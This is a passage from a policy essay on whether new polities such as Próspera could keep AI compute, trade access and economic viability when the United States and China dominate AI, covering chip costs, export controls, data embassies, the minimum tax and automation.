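In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research organisation Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent.

Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*).

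China is much weaker than the United States in AI hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total by the end of 2025, though the range is wide. A polity that fell out with Washington could not count on Beijing for chips, because China does not have enough for itself.

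A data centre on a country's own soil may still be subject to another government. In a paper on "compute sovereignty", Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish between having AI data centres on a country's territory, having data centres owned by its own companies, and having chips from its own companies. They surveyed nine large cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these providers had 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips, in 33 countries. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one. Hawkins and colleagues found that domestic companies ran the local data centres only in the United States, China and a few European countries. The survey leaves out small local providers, so it probably understates what some countries have.

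In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked at 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent and accounted for 5 per cent of the investment. These are rough estimates because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. The operator's nationality matters because both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it.

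### What a city of 10,000 would need

Suppose a new city of 10,000 people wanted to run an open-weight model for its residents, businesses and offices. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the number of chips depends on how many tokens people need at the busiest time of day:

chips = (residents × tokens per resident per day × peak factor) ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second per chip)

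Assume that peak demand is three times the average, and that one chip equal to an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, writes 500 tokens a second when it serves many people at once. If residents mostly ask questions and draft letters, using a generous 20,000 tokens a day each, the formula gives 14 chips. If AI agents do much of the city's office work and write a million tokens a day for each resident, it gives about 700.

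The model also has to fit in the chips' memory. A large open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so even a single user would need 13 chips. Two standard eight-chip servers would therefore cover the light case.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one. The largest models of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, finishing in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips.

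| | Light use | Heavy use | Training a frontier model of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalent chips | 16 | 700 | 145,000 |
| Power | 22 kilowatts | 1 megawatt | 200 megawatts |
| Cost to install | $0.8 million | $35 million | $7.2 billion |
| Cost per resident | $80 | $3,500 | $720,000 |

The power figures assume 700 watts per chip, doubled because, according to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. The cost figures assume $50,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and the building. Epoch AI's *AI chips* confirms only that such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

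If the city replaced its chips every five years, paid $0.30 per kilowatt-hour and employed ten engineers at $150,000, heavy use would cost about $1,100 per resident a year, roughly a quarter of what Ciudad Morazán's intended tenants earned. Light use, with three engineers, would cost under $100. The heavy-use estimate is much less certain, because agents read far more text than they write and their workload is growing quickly. If use were ten times heavier, the city would have to spend $35,000 per resident on chips, more than most towns could raise.

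The city could not train a frontier model. Its 700 chips would need 57 years for the training run alone, and developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments beforehand. It could adapt an existing model to its own laws and languages, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing.

Small models are also getting better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, matched Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times its size, on several benchmarks because its developers had chosen the training data carefully. That comparison favors the small model, since small models usually fall short on long or unfamiliar tasks. Still, residents could run a model of about this size on a laptop without any help from the city, as the programmer Simon Willison was doing in November 2026 with Qwen 3.8, an open-weight Chinese model with 27 billion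 parameters (Willison (2026)).

### Where a pole can cut access

A polity that buys AI from the AI powers needs a model and chips to run it on, either its own or rented in the cloud. An AI power can withhold any of these, and the polity would notice the loss of some sooner than others.

A ban on chip exports would take the longest to hurt the city, because the chips it already has would keep working for years. But the city could not replace them or keep up with other users. The United States can impose such a ban almost anywhere, because American companies design most of the leading chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them using American technology. Washington extended its controls beyond China to countries including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2023, as Lennart Heim recalls in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

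Small buyers have sometimes faced looser rules. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have let most buyers order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a full licence, enough for the city's 700. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed ending the exceptions for small orders as a possible part of a replacement. Even without a ban, a small city would be a minor customer in a long queue. Chip production now limits how fast anyone can build data centres, and CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, concludes that the shortage gives the United States more leverage over who gets chips.

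Renting chips in the cloud avoids most of this. Epoch AI notes that even Chinese customers may generally use American-controlled chips in data centres outside China, subject to some restrictions. But a cloud provider can end the service at once. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi and had its services back within days. Microsoft could ignore a new city's court much more easily than a court in India, a country of 1.4 billion people.

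Access to a model can disappear suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny two models released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both down for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, had returned on 26 June for a set of approved American organisations, but foreign partners had to wait for further talks with the government.

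The government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, not because of anything a foreign country had done. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same software flaws, among them Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it and the government settled the matter in under three weeks. Anyone abroad who had built a service on Fable 5 lost access to the model for 19 days because of a dispute they had no part in.

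The government had issued an executive order ten days earlier that disclaimed any intention to create a licensing system. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, argues that it has one anyway. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request and got approval for a broad release in July. The framework behind such decisions is unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The test that decides which models it covers is classified, according to Reddy in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. A foreign customer therefore cannot know in advance which models Washington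 might restrict.

Some commentators took comfort from how quickly the ban ended. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the ban was hard to sustain while similar models were available elsewhere, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits would hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. This constrains Washington only while the rivals are close behind. The June order was also unusually disruptive because it hit American users as well as foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If companies learn to do that, the next order could exclude foreigners, or the residents of one unwelcome city, with little effect on anyone else.

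Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. But his evidence is mostly about things people can copy. A user of Fable 5 never has a copy, so the government only has to order one company to restrict access.

Sherman's point applies fully to open-weight models. As Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers cannot control these models once they have published them. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the leading American models, but a city that has downloaded one can use it for as long as it has working chips, whatever Beijing or Washington decides later.

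The protection covers only models that have already been released. A Chinese company could stop publishing new ones, or its government could make it stop, and the city's model would fall further behind each month. The developer also chose what the model learned, including which political subjects it avoids. Engineers can change some of that by retraining the model, but they cannot easily check for everything a developer might have put in. A model that is some months old is good enough for translation, teaching and office work, but it might not be for defending a computer network against attackers with newer models.

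### Who hears about a flaw first

Advanced AI models are very good at finding the software flaws that let intruders in. Attackers and defenders can both use them, so a defender that gets a model a few months early can repair its software before attackers can look for the same flaws. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)).

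AI companies have tried to give defenders this head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking ability. It offered the model through Project Glasswing to selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that they could secure their own software. In September OpenAI initially limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

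A new city would be unlikely to make such a list, but it would still benefit, because most of its computers would run software from companies like Microsoft and Google and get the same repairs as other customers' computers. The danger is in software that only the city uses. New jurisdictions tend to write a lot of it because they want their own land register, company register, courts and online residency. An intruder who altered Próspera's land register, for example, could do great harm to people whose apartments are listed nowhere else, and no Glasswing partner has any reason to check its software.

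A striking case of unequal knowledge came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) describes no immediate threat to the public. It does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are keeping their methods secret.

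This was probably responsible, since publishing the details would have helped criminals before anyone could respond. But the government of one AI pole now knows something about other countries' secrets that those countries don't. The National Security Agency, which is urging Americans to switch to newer cryptography, also intercepts foreign communications. Someone who had moved to a charter city to escape American reach would have good reason to worry about this. China may know as well, since the two companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

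The weakness has not been made public, but anyone may use the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and, according to the companies, do not share the flaw. A new polity would have an advantage in adopting them because it has few old systems to convert. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, whereas a town founded next year could start with the new standards. Messages that someone recorded before the switch would remain at risk, however. Projects that depend on blockchains, such as Srinivasan's network state with its public census, might also be at risk if the weaknesses affect the signatures those systems use. A blockchain can change its cryptography only when enough of the people who run it agree.

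### Proofs that anyone can check

AI also gives small defenders access to mathematical proofs that a program lacks certain faults, which were previously too expensive for them. A computer checks every step of such a proof, but writing one used to take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found.

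A polity that trusts neither AI pole can use the library without trusting whoever wrote the proof. A city engineer can download both, run the checker on the city's own machine and get the same answer as an engineer in Washington or Beijing. A small city could also use its own open-weight model to write proofs for its land register. A weaker model might need more attempts, but it would do no harm because the checker would reject every bad proof.

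But the proof covers only the statement that someone chose to prove. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, cautions that such proofs are very sensitive to how people formulate the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes a human expert. A software library may be free of memory errors and still send data to the wrong person. The city would need at least one or two people who could tell whether a proof covers what the city needs. Proofs would not protect it from a careless official, a stolen password or physical force, such as when the Thai navy towed away Elwartowski's cabin.

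### Data embassies and zones for AI

Several governments are creating special zones for AI, and some have put the data under a different law from the land. Estonia did this first, in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important registers in a Luxembourg data centre. The copies have protections like those of an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Estonia, which borders Russia, wanted its government to keep functioning even if it lost control of its territory. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

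Saudi Arabia proposes to make a business of hosting data embassies. The draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published in April 2025, would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under another country's laws (Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*). CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* describes three kinds of hub, which could be whole data centres or separate parts of one. A Private Hub is for a foreign government's own use and comes with privileges like those of diplomats. In an Extended Hub, an operator serves customers under a foreign state's law by agreement with that state. A Virtual Hub holds ordinary customers' data under the law of the country where each customer is domiciled.

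The foreign country's courts could order a Virtual Hub to hand over or preserve data, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce their final orders. But Saudi Arabia could step in if this threatened its "vital interests", according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*. The exception is broad, and Saudi Arabia alone would decide when it applied. Ashurst also questions how practical the scheme is in *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*. As of 2026, the government had still not enacted the law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

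New jurisdictions would get little from data embassies or Saudi Virtual Hubs. A data embassy needs a treaty between governments, which Próspera cannot sign. In a Saudi Virtual Hub, a Próspera company would presumably count as domiciled in Honduras, so its data would be subject to the courts that annulled the ZEDE law.

The other AI zones leave most existing law in place. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with 5,000 times the power the city of 10,000 would need for heavy AI use. An Emirati company, G42, is building it, and American companies are to operate the data centres, with OpenAI as the first big user. Britain's AI Growth Zones, starting with Culham in Oxfordshire, offer faster planning decisions and grid connections. In the United States, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed special compute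 zones, where developers would get quicker permits and power in return for strict security against theft.

| Arrangement | Whose law covers the data | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg | Estonia's | Either government, under the agreement |
| Saudi hubs, if the draft becomes law | The foreign state's, except where Saudi vital interests are at stake | Saudi Arabia |
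| Abu Dhabi campus | The Emirates', and American law for American operators | The Emirates, or the United States by refusing chips |
| UK AI Growth Zones | Britain's, and American law for American operators | Britain |
| US special compute zones (proposed) | American | The United States |

All of these are zones for machines. Nobody could move to one to live under different rules.

### Does hosting compute give a small state leverage?

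The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that a country can gain influence over the whole of AI by becoming indispensable in one part of it, such as energy. The Gulf states are the best example, because they have land, money and cheap power. Demand for such places is large. Planned data centres of more than a gigawatt outside the United States and Europe total almost 24 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

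In the 1970s the American economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between governments and foreign mining companies. A company can demand generous terms before it digs a mine, but it cannot take the mine away afterwards, so the government can then raise its taxes. The host of a data centre may gain similar bargaining power, because a data centre is also expensive and hard to move.

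But a data centre ages much faster than a mine. Epoch AI reports that the AI computing power manufacturers sell each year is growing about 2.5-fold annually, so today's impressive chips will be unremarkable in a few years. A host that seized a data centre would have ageing chips and no supplier to replace them, and it might not get the models either, if the developer kept them elsewhere or could delete them. Each time the chips need replacing, the state that licenses the new ones regains bargaining power. Hosting therefore seems to make a small country more dependent, though the operator's home state would also lose something if the two countries fell out.

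To get their chips, the Emirates agreed to tighter security rules and to invest in American data centres at least as powerful as those in Abu Dhabi. These terms fit Thorhallsson and Steinsson's account of the concessions small states make in return for shelter. The Emirates' location is another risk. Epoch AI suggested in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could disrupt investment in the region.

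Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell "sovereign AI" packages. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these add local control over data and machines but often shift a country's dependence rather than reduce it. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence," in which a country lists its dependencies, spreads its purchases among suppliers and insists on systems it can move between them.

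Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that states other than the United States and China pool some compute, because a country with no fallback cannot credibly threaten to leave a supplier. A city of 10,000 could do a modest version of this alone. It could use American or Chinese frontier models for everyday work while they were available, and keep an open-weight model, spare chips and its own copies of its records in case they became unavailable. The hardware for light use would cost less than a million dollars.

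It would also be too small to attract much attention. A dominant AI power might think a very large data centre worth seizing, but not two servers in a town hall basement.

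## Could a new polity earn its living if a few AI powers dominate trade?

A town that runs its own servers still has to earn the money to pay for them, and a small town earns most of its money from outsiders. It also makes little of what it uses, so it needs other governments to let goods, money and people through. Próspera had trouble with this when Honduran officials stopped cooperating.

### What Próspera could not do alone

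Próspera had its own customs powers on paper, and Próspera ZEDE lists a Customs and Port Authority among the bodies it has authorised. But a customs stamp is useful only if officials at the next port accept it. According to the developer's filing, the head of Honduras's customs service refused to recognise the zone's customs powers. After the developer went to arbitration in December 2022, the service suspended the work it had agreed to do in the zone but kept accepting payment for it.

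The restrictions hurt the Circular Factory, a small factory that opened in the zone in 2023. According to the developer, it cannot import some of its raw materials or sell its products abroad, so it mostly uses local materials and sells to local customers. The developer has been buying its output, including cabins for hotels, to keep it from closing.

Companies in the zone also had trouble with banks. In June 2022 Ficohsa, a Honduran bank, froze the accounts of one of the developer's subsidiaries and began rejecting transfers from the United States to companies registered in Próspera. Its executives blamed pressure from the national banking regulator but would not put that in writing. The tax authority stopped issuing the identification numbers that companies need to open local accounts. Another bank, Banco Atlántida, backed out of a loan for the first apartment tower, so the developer had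 to pay for the whole building itself. The developer later persuaded a few financial technology firms to serve the zone.

This is the developer's own account, and its claim about the regulator is second-hand. But it is plausible, and it shows that a government can badly damage a small economy without closing it.

A small polity needs at least five things from others, and an AI pole could withhold any of them.

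| What the polity needs | Who provides it | What an AI pole could do |
|---|---|---|
| Customs recognition | The host's customs service and every country that buys its goods | Refuse its goods or raise tariffs on them |
| Payments | Local banks, and the foreign banks through which they handle dollars | Bar its own banks from dealing with the polity's banks |
| Internet links | Cable owners, the countries where the cables land, satellite companies | Order its companies to end the service |
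| Air and sea access | The host and the states at the other end of the route | Refuse landing rights or port calls |
| Visas | The host for entry, other states for travel abroad | Refuse visas to its residents |

Recognition as a state would help with some of these problems, but not enough to make a polity safe. Andorra has been a UN member since 1993, but in March 2015 the US Treasury accused one of its five banks, Banca Privada d'Andorra, of laundering money and proposed to cut it off from American banks. Andorra's authorities took over the bank within days.

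China has used its customs system in a similar way. In late 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office with "Taiwanese" in its name, Lithuanian exporters found that China's customs software no longer listed their country. The European Union took up Lithuania's case at the World Trade Organization, but a charter city would have no such ally.

### The 15 per cent minimum tax

Zones most commonly offer low taxes, but a larger economy can cancel that advantage by collecting the tax that the zone does not. In 2021 more than 135 governments agreed to do this to large companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules, set out the details in *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)* (2021). The rules apply to corporate groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15 per cent on its profits in any country, another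 tax makes up the difference.

*Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains who can collect this top-up tax. The country where the group earned the profit can collect first. If it does not, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

Some profit is exempt. The exempt amount depends on the group's payroll and on the value of its buildings and equipment in the country, and will eventually be 5 per cent of each. Suppose a German group earns $100 million in a zone that takes 2 per cent of its profit, and has no other business in the host country. It pays $20 million a year in wages there and owns $60 million of buildings and machines. Following the steps in OECD Pillars' *ETR Calculation and Top-Up Tax*, the calculation is

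top-up tax = (15% − 2%) × ($100m − 5% × $20m − 5% × $60m) = 13% × $96m = $12.48 million

Including the $2 million it pays to the zone, the group's total tax is $14.48 million. It would have paid $15 million in a country with a 15 per cent tax, so the zone saves it about half a million dollars instead of $13 million.

If a host country does not collect the top-up tax, Germany collects it instead. For this reason, 46 jurisdictions had introduced their own top-up taxes by January 2026, including most of those with low or no taxes.

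The United States has since won different terms for its own companies. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then drafted heavy taxes on countries that applied the last of the three top-up rules to American companies. Bruegel reports that Congress dropped the proposal in June 2025, after France and Germany accepted the American position.

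On 5 January 2026 the 147 governments now in the group agreed that companies based in countries with an "eligible" tax system would be exempt from top-up taxes everywhere except in the country where they earned the profit. Only the United States was on the list of eligible systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*.

American companies pay their own country's minimum tax of about 14 per cent instead. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, identify the main difference. The global rules check each country separately, but the American tax looks at a company's foreign profits as a whole, so high taxes in one country can make up for low taxes in another. (Milin and Georges wrote for the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns against tax havens.)

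Suppose the group in the example is American and earns another $200 million in countries that tax it at 21 per cent. It then pays $44 million in tax on earnings of $300 million, or 14.7 per cent, so it owes the United States almost no further tax.

| Group's home and host's policy | Paid to the zone | Top-up tax | Total on the zone's $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, host has no top-up tax | $2 million | $12.48 million, to Germany | $14.48 million |
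| American, host has no top-up tax | $2 million | None | $2 million |
| Either, host has its own top-up tax | $2 million | $12.48 million, to the host | $14.48 million |

A host could therefore choose not to charge the top-up tax and use the zone to attract large American companies. But it would depend on an exemption that governments will review by 2029 and that the US Congress could undo sooner by changing American tax law.

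Small countries had little influence over the deal. Estonia formally opposed the exemption in December 2025 (Pinner 2025, *Estonia Blocks OECD Adopting US' Global Min. Tax Exemption*), but the deal went through less than four weeks later. Estonia belongs to both the OECD and the European Union, and a new polity would have much less influence. Even China signed without an exemption of its own. Bruegel argues that the tax might have collapsed without the deal, so countries that depend on the revenue may have been right to accept it.

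Most companies in Próspera are far too small for the global rules to apply, but the American minimum tax has no size limit. A small American company whose only foreign profits came from a Próspera subsidiary would pay 2 per cent to the zone and about 11 per cent to the United States. The zone's tax rate is worth most to small companies whose owners live in countries that don't tax foreign profits.

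A zone can still compete for large companies by attracting real work. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes that the top-up tax is lower where a company has more staff and equipment. This favours places with factories, like Shenzhen in its early years.

### Do factories still need cheap workers?

Próspera's developer also planned for factories. In 2022, it and the engineering company Jacobs completed a master plan for a "nearshoring" hub at the port of Satuyé, in La Ceiba, where companies could make goods closer to their customers. The developer shelved the port after the repeal, but AI could weaken such plans even where a government keeps its promises.

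A low-wage zone could seem safe from automation for years and then lose its advantage in a particular task quite suddenly. As a rough illustration with assumed prices, suppose a robot costs $50,000, lasts five years, needs $10,000 a year for power and repairs, and does the work of two people by running for two shifts. It then costs $10,000 a year for each worker it replaces, which is far less than an American factory worker costs but more than twice what factory workers near Ciudad Morazán earned. If the robot's price fell to $20,000 and its running costs to $4,000 a year, the annual cost per worker replaced would be $4,000, which is less than the Honduran wage.

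*Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) similarly argues that factories relocate when robots' abilities cross certain thresholds. It treats those abilities as a range, whereas earlier research on factories returning to rich countries usually treated production as either automated or not. The framework is theoretical, so it is better evidence that the change could be abrupt than of when it will come.

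*Burning the Bridge* (2026), a paper on AI agents and developing economies, cites a 2022 model by Cristian Alonso and colleagues in which better robots pull investment towards rich countries. Rich countries have high wages, so they gain more from replacing workers, and they already have the other equipment that robots need. In the model, if robots replace only unskilled workers, a poor country can lose income permanently because the goods it exports become cheaper.

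Evidence on how factory robots affect poorer countries is mixed. Marius Faber found that robots in the United States reduced employment in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. But Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that industries in rich countries that adopted more robots bought more from poorer countries, because they produced more and needed more inputs. Vietnam's exports more than doubled between 2014 and 2024, even as Chinese factories installed robots in large numbers. Both studies cover older industrial robots, which mostly did repetitive jobs such as welding, so they may underestimate the effects of more capable machines.

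Office work is a less promising alternative to factories than it used to be. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated that generative AI could affect at least some tasks in 34 per cent of jobs in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. It found clerical work the most exposed. A zone that relied on call centres and bookkeeping might therefore lose its business sooner than one that relied on factories.

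*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes a related problem in which countries move into services before they have the industry to support them. Countries tend to do better when they expand into products similar to those they already make, as when a country that makes cars moves into electronics. A new city on empty land has no existing industry to build on, unless it draws on a neighbour's skills and suppliers, as Shenzhen did with Hong Kong's.

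AI creates some new work for poor places, such as labelling data to train models. But *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of this work in Europe, Africa and Latin America, found that workers in the countries where AI companies are based had better-paid tasks and other jobs to fall back on, while workers elsewhere depended more on the data tasks for a living.

Cheap labour will probably still attract some factories for years, especially in work such as sewing, where machines handle soft materials poorly. But Shenzhen had about three decades to turn factory wages into a richer economy, and a city founded now may not have that long. A zone could still collect rent and taxes from automated factories, but they would employ few people, and their owners would care more about power, tariffs and shipping than wages.

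### What a new polity could still sell

A new polity would need fairly rich residents or a valuable export to pay for even modest services. Under Próspera's revenue cap of 7.5 per cent, a town with annual output of $20,000 per person could collect at most $1,500 per person a year, and Honduras would take 12 per cent of that, leaving $1,320. If the government paid for heavy use of AI on the city's own chips, it would spend most of that, about $1,100 per resident a year.

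Permissive medical rules are the best prospect so far, because patients will fly in for a treatment they cannot get at home. The United States could stop unapproved products at its border. It could also refuse trial results from the zone, which would matter to companies hoping to sell their treatments to Americans later. Competition may be a bigger threat than these restrictions. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed clinics offer some drugs that have completed only the first stage of human trials. Hospitals in one district of Hainan may use medicines that foreign regulators have approved but China's regulator has not. If the United States or China loosened its rules further, fewer patients would have a reason to travel to Roatán.

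A polity that earned its living from permissive financial rules would depend more directly on the United States, because a financial centre needs banks that can move dollars. Próspera's financial centre could not attract established institutions, and one of the developer's witnesses says the few firms that persisted soon withdrew or failed. Cryptocurrency reduces the need for banks, but many users want tokens tied to the dollar, and their issuers can freeze them. Tether, the largest issuer, has often done so at the request of American investigators. China could do less to a centre that served non-Chinese customers, but it bans cryptocurrency trading at home and could punish Chinese customers.

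A new polity could earn rent by providing land and energy for data centres, which need few workers. In July 2026 Honduras signed an agreement with Próspera that recognises the zone as an intermediary with foreign investors. Radio Progreso reports that the plans include energy and data centres. It objects that they extend to Satuyé, which it describes as indigenous territory, and that the Garífuna people there were not consulted beforehand. The United States could stop such a project by refusing export licences for the chips, and an American cloud company could stop it by deciding to build elsewhere.

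Próspera earns very little from residence fees. It says it charges $130 a year for either full residency or e-residency, so the 255 physical residents and 422 e-residents it had in March 2026 would bring in about $88,000 a year. Wealthy residents bring in more through taxes and land purchases, but American and Chinese rules limit how many will come. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and China normally lets each person change only $50,000 a year into foreign currency, which makes it hard to move a fortune out legally.

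Sovereign states can sell citizenship, which is more valuable. Vanuatu, in the Pacific, and several Caribbean countries do. But buyers mostly want the travel that a passport allows, and other governments decide that. The European Union ended visa-free travel for Vanuatu's citizens because of its passport sales. In December 2025 the United States announced entry restrictions on citizens of Antigua and Barbuda and of Dominica because those countries had sold citizenship to people who did not live there.

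### Doing business with both sides

The record of small states is better than these risks suggest. The economists William Easterly and Aart Kraay found in 2000 that, allowing for region, small states were richer than larger ones and grew about as fast, though their incomes rose and fell more sharply. The comparison covers only states that existed, so places that failed to become states or lost their independence do not lower the average, but it does show that small states can be rich.

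Rivalry between large powers can bring business to other countries. When the United States raised tariffs on China starting in 2018, companies moved some production to Vietnam and Mexico, which bought more Chinese parts and sold more finished goods to Americans. A small polity could do something similar with services, such as arbitrating disputes between American and Chinese companies that do not trust each other's courts.

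AI might also make a small population less of a handicap. A town of a few hundred people could run its offices and serve foreign customers without attracting thousands of clerks. Singapore seems to be using this advantage already. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people there used its Claude models more than four times as much as the country's working-age population would predict. That figure covers only one company's models, and users pay part of what they earn to that company in fees.

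Intermediaries have to be careful, though. In 2025 the United States announced a 40 per cent tariff on goods it judged to be rerouted through third countries to avoid higher duties. Countries that had gained from the trade war had to work out how much Chinese content their exports could contain.

A zone is in a weaker position than Singapore because its host country decides which powers it can deal with. Honduras broke off relations with Taiwan and recognised Beijing in 2023, and Próspera had no say. Under Asfura, Honduras has moved closer to the United States, which he calls its largest trading partner. In March 2026 USTDA, an American government agency that promotes exports, agreed to fund a study for a Honduran port and rail corridor. Investors who wanted a place that was neutral between the United States and China would have little reason to choose Próspera.

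A zone could do better in a country that already trades heavily with both China and the United States, such as Malaysia. Forest City, where Srinivasan's Network School rents space, is inside a special economic zone that Malaysia and Singapore agreed to create in January 2025. Companies there can sell to customers in both countries because Malaysia has kept its access to both markets, but they would lose that advantage if Malaysia had to choose between them.

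## Would new jurisdictions protect variety in how people live, and for whom?

Many supporters of new jurisdictions want them to offer variety as well as a good living. They believe that people want different things from life, that no government knows the best rules for everyone, and that many small polities would leave more room for different ways of living than a world in which two AI powers set most of the rules. Critics reply that the variety is mainly for people with money, and that voters and neighbours bear the burden.

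### Many utopias

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, which would do little beyond protecting people's rights. At the end of the book he asked readers to suppose that anyone could create a world by imagining it, and that everyone in that world could do the same. People would leave any world that was worse for them than one they could imagine, so a king who imagined a world of servants would soon lose them. The worlds that lasted would be those whose members could not imagine a better one that others would also agree to stay in.

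Real people can't do this, but they can found communities and leave them. Nozick thought a minimal state came closest to the imaginary case because it would let people join whatever communities they liked. He saw no reason to believe in "one community which will serve as ideal for all people", as quoted in Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023). The communities would not have to be libertarian. A commune could ban private property and a religious town could ban alcohol, as long as members had agreed to the rule and could leave.

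Enthusiasts soon connected this to new jurisdictions. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) proposes seasteads, charter cities and free zones to give people more options. The post concedes that the thought experiment leaves out some real problems, including the cost of moving and the harm communities do to one another.

The blogger Scott Alexander described how such a world might deal with these problems in Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to settle there. Conservative Christians, social justice activists, free-market purists and people who want to lose weight all found communities with their own charters. The wizard then sets up a central government, UniGov, which runs a common army to stop communities from invading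 each other. It also stops them from polluting each other or broadcasting films to places that don't want them. Above all, it guarantees that anyone can leave, by teaching every child about the other communities and giving a free ticket to anyone who asks.

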